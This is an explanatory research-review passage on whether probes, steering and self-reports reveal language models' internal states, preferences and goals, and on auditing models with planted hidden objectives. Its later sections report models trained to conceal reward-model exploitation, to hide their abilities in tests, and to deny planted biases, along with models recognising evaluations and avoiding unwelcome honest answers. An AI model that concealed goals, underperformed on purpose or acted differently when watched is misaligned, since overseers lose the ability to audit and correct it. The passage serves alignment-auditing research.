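Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared probes and self-reports on four affective states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They took no position on whether models feel anything. Each of the eight models (1 to 27 billion parameters) held 100 ten-turn conversations with another AI model playing the user. The topics ranged from balcony herb gardens to a rough performance review.

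For the wellbeing probe, each model answered 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be sad and once under instructions to be happy. The other three probes were built the same way. To check the probes, a separate model compared two replies steered in opposite directions. It picked out the one steered to be happier or more focused between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state.

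After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate its state, such as how happy it was right now, from 0 to 9. They did this in a copy of the conversation so that earlier ratings could not affect later turns. They read the probe twice, first over the reply the model had just given and then at the point where it began to answer the rating question. With eight models and four states, there were 32 model-state pairs.

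| | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant positive association | 13 | 19 |
| Variance in ratings explained, in those pairs | 2.0% | 13.6% |
| Variance in ratings explained, in all 32 pairs | 1.0% | 8.4% |

The later reading has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same step of computation that produces the rating. But the question also shifts the probe's score, which differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the score just as far, so the shift cannot be due to the question being about feelings.

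The rating question also changed which turns scored higher than others. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies correlated at .50, but the score after the question correlated at only .12 with the score at the start of the next ordinary reply.

The ratings were also unspecific. Even after the question, a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairs. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating was strongly related to the interest probe (.77) and hardly at all to the wellbeing probe (.10). The averages below show the same problem. The last two rows are standardised slopes, which can be read much like correlations.

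| Comparison | Average |
|---|---|
| Ratings of two different states | .23 |
| Probe scores for two different states, before the question | −.10 |
| Probe scores for two different states, after the question | .02 |
| Rating and probe for the same state, before the question | .05 |
| Rating and probe for the same state, after the question | .20 |

By the usual standard of convergent and discriminant validity, the last two rows should have the highest values. Instead, as in the first IAT experiment, two scores from the same method agree better than two measures of the same thing. Here the method variance is in the self-reports, since the probes for different states hardly correlate. Some of this variance may reflect the general mood of the conversation, because a model's ratings of itself were related to its ratings of the user nearly as closely as to its ratings of "the assistant".

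### Whether one badly measured state is enough

Several of these results are consistent with probes and self-reports being poor measures of the same state. The wellbeing rating was weakly but positively associated with the earlier probe score in all eight models. Steering along a probe's direction moved the matching rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs, so the ratings depend on these directions to some extent. However, when Martorell and Bianchi also steered the two smallest Llama models in 20 random directions, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

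Random error alone probably cannot explain the rest. If both measures were noisy readings of one state, their shared variance would equal the product of their reliabilities. The ratings share 8.4% of their variance with the later probe score, so their reliability would have to be at least .084. They share only 1.0% with the earlier score, so that score's reliability could be at most about .12, and it could not correlate above .35 with any other measure. But its median correlation with a separate reading from the start of the same reply was .32 to .45, depending on the state. The calculation is rough because those correlations include differences between conversations and the variance figures do not.

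For wellbeing, interest and focus, the average probe score also fell over the ten turns while the average rating rose. Random error does not produce opposite trends, but a tendency for the model to give higher numbers in longer conversations could.

A test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model is harder to attribute to noise. When Martorell and Bianchi steered only the model's last reply before the rating question, the probe's reading of that reply moved by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, but the rating hardly changed. Even a very noisy report of the earlier state should change when that state changes so much. Steering only from the question onwards had most of the effect on the rating that steering throughout had. In this model at least, the rating seems to depend mainly on what the model computes once the question arrives. The focus rating was a partial exception, since it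 moved by 0.8 points when the whole conversation before the question was steered.

Asking models how they had felt while writing their last reply, rather than how they felt "right now", strengthened the association with the earlier probe score by at most .05, so the "right now" wording did not fully explain the problem. The association was no stronger in larger models, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters. Martorell and Bianchi note that the developer Anthropic found at most moderate correlations between self-reported sentiment and emotion probes in a newer model, but the company read the probes only after the question.

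These probes measured affective states, and goals may behave differently. They were trained on replies written in different tones, while every rating question required a one-digit answer, so the switch from conversation to a single digit may account for much of the displacement. A goal instilled by training might persist through that switch. To test this, researchers would have to read a goal probe before and after asking the model about the goal, then compare the change with the change produced by an unrelated question in the same format.

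### Probes that agree for the wrong reason

Researchers who build a probe for deception have to decide which examples to call deceptive. A common shortcut is to tell the model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half, then use the instruction as the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often this label matches whether the model actually lied:

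agreement = ½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive]

If a model lies 10% of the time under the first instruction and 60% under the second, the agreement is ½ × (.9 + .6), or .75, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Perfect obedience is also a problem, because the two labels then coincide in every example and the data don't determine whether the probe learns to detect lies or instructions to lie. When the researchers tested such probes on a model's own statements in a game, the probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers.

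True statements are also usually likely ones, and a model that answers truthfully is usually doing what the user asked. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on cases where the true answers were the less likely and less obedient ones, and several earlier probes did badly. A probe trained on examples in which truth and instructions conflicted did by far the best, ranking truthful answers above false ones about 98% of the time. The information was therefore available to the probes, but the usual training examples did not distinguish truth from obedience.

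A probe can be highly accurate and still make this kind of error. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes for a concept often classify examples well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often flagged harmless text as deceptive, including sarcasm, answers in the voice of a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model was only translating or rehearsing. A high deception score on a model's statement about its goals could therefore mean only that the model is playing a part.

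One safeguard is to build several probes and check whether they agree. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes based on differently worded types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies. Within one cluster, their scores correlated between .84 and .97. The researchers concluded that the probes detect a common mechanism. Control probes formed a separate cluster, which supports this conclusion.

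But probes made by the same procedure can share its mistakes. Suppose two probes are fitted to the same examples, and the dishonest examples happen to be mostly about money. In each probe's scores, 10% of the variance reflects deception, 80% reflects talk of money and 10% is random error. The two probes will correlate .90 with each other but only .32 with deception. A third probe with the same proportions, but fitted to examples where dishonesty happens to coincide with a different topic, would correlate only .10 with either of them. That low correlation is better evidence of how well the probes measure deception than the .90 is. Schimmack's objection to treating two near-identical IATs as independent measures applies here too.

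Probes that share labels or training examples can agree falsely, because the shared data can carry the same accidental cue into every probe. Building probes by the same method is less risky and does not always produce false agreement. Martorell and Bianchi built all four of their probes the same way, and the scores hardly correlated.

### Answer format and examples in the prompt

A model's stated preferences can depend heavily on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and protection. The researchers measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values it put first, and revealed preferences by having it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflict. They used each method to rank the values. In some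 versions the model had to choose, and in others it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference". The researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher overall; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
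| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

A model with no real preference between two values still has to pick one under forced choice, which adds noise to the ranking. This probably explains the rise from .2 to .7. The fall in the last row occurred because many models gave too few definite answers to produce a meaningful ranking. For example, 16 values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them gives only 12 definite answers, and it takes at least 15 to connect all the values in one ranking.

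In human studies, agreement tends to rise when the two measures have the same format. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, it was highest when the formats differed, so matching them does not guarantee a fair comparison. The format can also affect whether agreement appears to improve as models become more capable. More capable models showed closer agreement in the middle version (a correlation of .58 across 16 models), but there was no clear relationship in the other two. The study did not use probes, but anyone who compares a probe with a model's stated preferences will also have to choose a format.

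Examples in the prompt can also distort a self-report. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), researchers steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers. They then asked each model, without steering, to predict what it would answer under one of these interventions, but showed it examples from another. In all three models, the wording of the prediction moved away from the correct emotion and towards the one in the examples, by about 6% to 14% of the largest possible shift. Some shift is unsurprising, since models learn from examples in a prompt, but it means that the prompt may be the reason a self-report is correct.

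### Two distortions that training introduces

Training can also teach a model how to describe itself. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, distorts self-reports in two ways. Through what they call persona installation, the model learns to describe itself as warm, absorbed and in search of meaning. Through attribution gating, it learns not to claim distress, loss of control or dangerous ambitions for itself, though it readily attributes them to others.

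They wrote a questionnaire with 24 items for each. A typical item of the first kind is "Even little things can make me happy", and a typical item of the second is "gaining power is one of my ambitions". The scales are reliable by human standards. Versions with no items in common correlated .84 when they measured the same trait and .27 when they measured different traits, and scores correlated .93 over eight months.

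The evidence for persona installation is strong. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training, and scores on the warm self-description rose in 62 of them, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had to question the raw models in a different format, which could account for some of the rise.

Gating is less uniform. Post-training slightly raised scores on the second scale on average (.04), with large changes in both directions. Gating appears when models are compared by size. Size was almost unrelated to these claims among raw models, but larger post-trained models made fewer of them than smaller ones (−.42). Plisiecki and colleagues had not predicted this, so it needs confirmation in new models. Asking models to answer as a typical person provides more direct evidence. In an earlier sample of 41 assistants, the quarter that claimed the least scored .19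 on distress items when they answered as themselves and .47 when they played a human. The quarter that claimed the most scored .54 and .58.

In Fazio's MODE model, people adjust an answer as they give it. With gating, developers have already made the adjustment through the training data. A low score therefore shows only that the model would probably deny an ambition whether or not it had one, not that it is hiding one. This is a serious problem for self-reports of goals, because the goals that most worry safety researchers are the ones developers train models to deny.

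The consistency of a model's self-reports is weak evidence that they are accurate. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model's ratings of its own sentiment were mildly positive and highly consistent across repeated interviews. The concern the model raised most often was that it may answer positively only because it was trained to. That concern is itself a self-report, which training may also have shaped.

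### Suspicion of being tested

People who know that a test is about prejudice may answer more carefully. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2024 study in which language models similarly gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions when they could infer that someone was assessing them. Newer models can often infer this. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5. The model did not always put this awareness into words, so a researcher who reads only its answers could miss it.

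The test setting can affect probes too. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that emotion probes on Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and less sadness when the interviewer began by saying that the questions came from Anthropic's model welfare team. If such an introduction raises both the probe's score and the model's own rating, pooling interviews with and without it will inflate the agreement between the two measures, just as pooling villain requests with ordinary ones would. Researchers can check for this by asking the model the same questions in conversations that look like ordinary use.

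## Two goals, two systems or neither in a language model

Faulty measurement explains many disagreements between a probe and a model's statements, but probably not all of them. The other interpretations of the human data could also be true of models, and they are easier to test in models than in people because researchers can steer a model or train it further. But before an interpretation can be tested, it has to predict something that an experiment could contradict.

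### What each reading predicts

On the two-goals reading, a model represents two aims separately, and each drives some outputs of its own. Suppose a bank's chatbot aims both to serve customers and to sell the bank's own investment fund. Removing the sales aim from its activations should make it recommend the fund less often without changing what it says about its goals. Removing the service aim should change what it says about its goals and also some of its other behavior, such as how often it explains fees. If the service aim affected only the chatbot's answers to questions about its goals, it would be a habit of speech rather than a goal.

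On the two-systems reading, the model learns or computes its actions and its descriptions of itself through separate processes. Training that changes either one should then leave the other unchanged.

The third reading follows Sherman and Klein, who think people construct evaluations as they respond. On this reading, a model likewise stores no goal and assembles a preference from the context each time. If so, its probe scores and statements should both change when its role or setting changes.

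The figures in this table are invented. In the example, researchers have found one direction that predicts when the chatbot recommends the fund and another that predicts what it says about its goals.

| Intervention | Recommends the fund | Explains fees | Says customers come first | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 95% | |
| Remove the recommendation direction | 20% | 80% | 95% | Two goals |
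| Remove the statement direction | 70% | 35% | 40% | Two goals |
| Remove the recommendation direction | 20% | 35% | 95% | Two systems |
| Remove the statement direction | 70% | 80% | 40% | Two systems |
| Remove either direction | 68% | 79% | 94% | No stored goal |
| Tell the model to act as a salesman | 95% | 30% | 35% | No stored goal |

If a single goal lay behind everything, removing either direction should move all three percentages.

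Only the column on fees distinguishes two goals from two systems. If the model has two goals, its explanations of fees change along with its statements, because both come from the aim of serving customers. They change along with its recommendations if it has two systems, because explaining and recommending are both actions. Researchers who recorded only recommendations and statements could not tell these readings apart.

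The last reading is the hardest to establish. Removing a direction may fail because the researchers chose the wrong one. A model with a stored goal could also play a salesman when told to, as an actor can play someone whose politics he rejects. Researchers would have to try many roles and find that nothing carries over between them.

Steering results can also mislead, because adding a direction may give the model a different goal to work from or may only push the output towards words that such a goal would produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to tell the difference in a simple case. The researchers fine-tuned models to keep track of a changing state, then altered a model's internal record of one step without changing the visible text. If they change the record from 3 to 5 and the next operation is to add 2, a model that uses the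 record should continue with 7. The models did continue from the altered state, but the researchers warn that other kinds of steering may change behaviour without working this way.

A similar test for the chatbot would be to steer it towards selling the fund, then tell it that the bank now earns more from a second fund. The chatbot should switch to the second fund if it has a sales goal, but keep recommending the first if the steering has only pushed it towards certain words.

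### Whether shared weights rule out two systems

An obvious objection to the two-systems reading is that a language model is a single network. The same parameters, or weights, produce both its statements and its actions. But two outputs can depend on the same weights in very different ways. For a small training step that raises the score of some choice:

change in statement score ÷ change in choice score = (length of statement gradient ÷ length of choice gradient) × cosine of the angle between the gradients

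A score's gradient lists how much the score would change if each weight changed slightly. If the gradients of the choice score and the statement score have the same length and a cosine of .9, a step along the choice score's gradient that raises the choice score by 1 raises the statement score by .9. If the cosine is .05, the statement score rises by only .05, even though every weight affects both scores. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely the two routes overlap in each model.

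In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model's choices also changes what it says about them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. They randomly set how much each character cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training examples never mentioned these preferences. The models' later choices matched the intended preferences closely (.84 and .87). In separate conversations, the models rated how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these ratings correlated .54 and .50 with the preferences behind their choices.

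Models without this training could not guess the preferences (correlations of .10 and −.01), so training on choices had also changed the statements. This is evidence against completely separate routes to choices and statements. A second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, raised the trained models' correlations to .74 and .75 for characters not included in that round.

However, a model's report can be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training may have taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it then retrieves when asked. Its statements and choices would agree because the same training shaped both, even though the model computed them separately.

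In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this difference inside Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 steps of training on choices, the model's choices correlated .82 with the intended preferences, but its statements correlated only .25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps the figures were .92 and .83, although the training never included statements.

They then trained small add-ons for new characters on top of each version of the model, giving 32 matched pairs. For each add-on, they estimated how much each part contributed to choices and to statements. In the models with inaccurate statements, layer 49 contributed most to choices and layer 38 most to statements. In the models with accurate statements, layer 38 contributed most to both. The average cosine similarity between the contributions to choices and the contributions to statements was .08 in the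 inaccurate models and .34 in the accurate ones.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the inaccurate models stored their preferences too late in the network for the existing mechanisms for verbal report to use them. An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. The model could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but it reported them much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of layers because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences.

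So shared weights do not rule out two routes. But psychologists who propose two systems usually treat them as permanent features of the mind, whereas in Qwen3-32B the routes partly merged during training. Even in the accurate models, the cosine was only .34, so much of the computation could still be separate. The preferences were also very simple. Scores for individual models overlapped between the two groups, so a low cosine in one model is weak evidence about whether its statements are accurate.

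### A preference direction in Gemma and Qwen

The clearest attempt to find a stored preference comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in four steps:

1. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests.
2. They showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete.
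3. From many such choices they calculated a score for each task, so that a task with a higher score was more likely to win a pairing.
4. They fitted a linear probe that predicted these scores from the model's activations at the end of the task prompt.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated .87 with the scores for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still .83 and .87. A probe fitted to a separate program's representation of the same texts did worse, so the original probe was probably not just detecting the subject of the task.

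The probe's scores also tracked changes in preference. When the prompt said "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", changes in the scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about .95 with changes in the model's choices. In a harder test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for instance to give the character an interest in talks on AI. Of 50 tasks, the one matching the new interest showed the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

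It is less clear that the probe measures only preference. It scored true statements higher than false ones, by nearly two standard deviations in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues present this as evidence that the probe generalises, since a model may prefer saying true things. But the probe could equally lack discriminant validity and be detecting something broader, such as whether a text is acceptable or correct.

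Steering worked well in Gemma. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As the steering went from strongly against a task to strongly in favour of it, the model's chance of choosing that task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. In a small pilot on Qwen, the same method shifted choices by only about six percentage points, and much stronger steering barely increased the effect. The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering along its direction will work.

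Removing the direction from Gemma hardly affected its choices, which stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. The model therefore does not need the direction to choose, even though the direction can control its choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma spreads the computation over many other directions. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, leaving between 75% and 96% of choices unchanged. This is odd, because a random direction in a space of more than 5,000 dimensions should contain very little of anything the model uses, and it makes the comparison hard to interpret.

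### What happens when the model plays a role

Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. They then scored responses with the probe they had already fitted to the model's ordinary choices. Normally the probe scored harmless responses 4.5 points above harmful ones. Under the sadistic persona, it scored the harmful responses 1.2 points higher. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

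The sadist's preferences correlated −.15 with the ordinary assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them at .24. This is better than the assistant's preferences alone could do, but it explains only about 6% of the variance. Across pairs of the six personas, a probe's predictions resembled the preferences of the persona used to fit it (.67) more than those of the persona it was meant to predict (.43). Steering carried over much better than prediction. Steering along the assistant's direction moved the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% across the six personas.

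These results fit a version of the no-stored-goal reading. Gemma seems to keep some machinery for ranking options, while the role largely determines which options rank high. The ranking seems to form as the model reads the prompt. When the researchers copied in activations from the end of a prompt that listed the two tasks in reverse order, 57% of choices flipped.

Roles trained into the weights may work differently. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the probe fitted to the assistant failed to predict its preferences (−.10), although a new probe fitted to the sadist did so fairly well (.71). If this holds more widely, a probe could stop working when training gives a model new goals. The failure is not general, though, because the researchers found some transfer to fine-tuned characters in a smaller Llama model.

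The study does not systematically compare the probe with self-reports, so it does not show whether the model's statements follow the same direction. In one example, Gemma's rating of its own willingness went from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10 as the steering changed from negative to positive. But in another, positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it. To compare them properly, researchers would have the model rate all the tasks, then test whether the ratings agree with the probe and change when they steer along it.

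Studies that do measure statements have found that roles change statements more reliably than they change behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a persona with strong self-control raised models' self-reported self-control, but personas had little consistent effect on risk-taking or on giving way to the user. The researchers could tell whether a model had a persona from its self-reports, but not from its behaviour. That comparison favours self-reports because it used six self-reported traits and only one behavioural measure.

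Kocielnik and colleagues similarly found that personas changed models' statements without making those statements better predictors of behaviour in a separate conversation. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of 16 values into its prompt, but this rarely brought its choices into line with the ranking, and agreement fell in Claude models.

The results probably differ partly because some roles bear more directly on the choice than others. Gilg and colleagues' mathematician prompt describes a character who would rather solve a hard problem than write prose, and the model then chooses between tasks of these kinds. A prompt about self-control gives much less guidance on how to play a card game. None of these studies measured probe readings, statements and choices under the same roles, so none tests the full prediction that a preference assembled from context should move all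 three together.

### Acting on a state that the model denies

In one experiment, a model acted on an internal change while denying that it had any experiences. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a steering direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. They had each model write about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

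The text was identical in every condition, so the models could not respond to gloomier or happier wording. Only the stored results of their earlier computations differed. Five of the seven models still tended to choose a zone more often when the steering had been positive and less often when it had been negative.

The researchers then gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to control its own steering. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, positive steering on 4% to 5%, and random steering on about 7%. In one transcript, it removed the negative steering and wrote in the same reply that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

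This looks like a dissociation between what the model says and what it does, but a single transcript cannot show that the denial stayed constant while the steering changed. A model could also deny having experiences and still truthfully report a preference if asked. In this part of the study, the model could read what it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

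The model seems to have treated the zone as good or bad for anyone, so its preference may not have been about its own state. When the text described a woman called Maya visiting the zone, steering during her visits moved the model's choices about as much as steering during its own visits.

Earlier versions of OLMo-2-32B show how training can connect a representation to behaviour. The direction for pleasant and unpleasant states was almost the same before and after the model's training as an assistant. But it had little effect on the model's choices until developers trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Training could similarly connect a representation to a model's actions but not to its statements.

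### Checking measures against a known goal

Attitude researchers cannot check their measures against a person's true attitude. Even when they try to create an attitude towards an imaginary group, they need the disputed measures to find out whether they succeeded. With language models, researchers can train a goal into a model and then test which measures detect it.

Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who did not know the objective identified it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator later found it too, using conversation, data analysis and tools for examining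 the model's internals.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-reports on a replication of this model with 52 known behaviours. Asked 100 general questions about itself, the model reported only two of the behaviours. The researchers then attached an introspection adapter, a small add-on trained on hundreds of other models to make each describe its own planted behaviour. With the adapter, the model reported 16 behaviours, including one it had picked up without direct training. It never reported trying to get high scores from reward models.

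An adapter falls between a self-report and a probe. It produces a first-person statement, but only after researchers have altered the model, and like a probe it can give false positives. On two models trained to hide their abilities in tests, 33% of the answers described some form of this behaviour. On models trained to do other undesirable things, 16% of the answers falsely described it. If 5% of all models hide their abilities, one such answer would raise the probability that a particular model does so to about 10%. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an IAT score, because nobody knows which of the people who took the test have the attitude it is meant to measure.

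Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that when introspection adapters missed a behaviour, they consistently reported a wrong one. Their own adapter, which also uses the model's training data, detected all seven behaviours they tested and made false reports about half as often.

Researchers can also test the two-systems prediction about training directly by planting behaviours in models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle bias towards Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. The models then admitted their behaviours much less often, but every model still showed its behaviour more than an untrained model did. This resembles the effect of alignment training on stated bias and stereotyped word pairings.

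But the design of the training partly explains this separation. The training against admissions also included examples of the model carrying out the behaviour, which would have helped to preserve the behaviour. Before that training, many models readily admitted what they did, even those that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations alone. The experiment shows that developers can separate a model's statements from its actions, but not that the two are separate by default.

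Internal methods did not always do better than conversation. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified their behaviours in 35.5% of attempts. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted faults they did not have. The best method, at 58%, had a second AI write many text fragments for the model to continue outside the usual chat format.

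Other internal methods helped in some cases. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against admitting it, adding these methods raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against admitting it, the investigator did slightly worse with them than without. Some of these failures occurred because the investigator misread relevant evidence, as it often did. The results therefore measure how useful each tool was to that investigator, not how accurately each tool read the model.

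### The limits of a planted goal

Researchers who plant a goal know what they trained for, but not exactly what the model learned. The replication of Marks and colleagues' model may have a single aim, to please reward models, or dozens of separate habits. If it has only the habits, it was accurate in not stating an overall aim. The untrained behaviour it picked up is some evidence for a more general aim, but a single case is weak evidence.

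The experiments with Macbeth and the other characters avoid some of this uncertainty, because the researchers used the models' choices to estimate which preferences the models had learned. But a preference over five attributes of a flat is much simpler than a hidden objective, and nobody had trained the models to conceal it.

Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with narrow planted behaviours. An AI investigator could often work out what a model's training had been about by comparing its activations before and after training, even on unrelated text. These traces were far stronger than those left by ordinary chat training, so a method that works on planted goals may fail on goals that develop gradually. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated material into the training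 as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

Models also have preferences that nobody deliberately planted. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then answer it. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, with an estimated chance of only about 14% of choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one. Developers probably did not train the models on documents describing this preference, so a method that finds planted goals by detecting traces of such documents could easily miss it.
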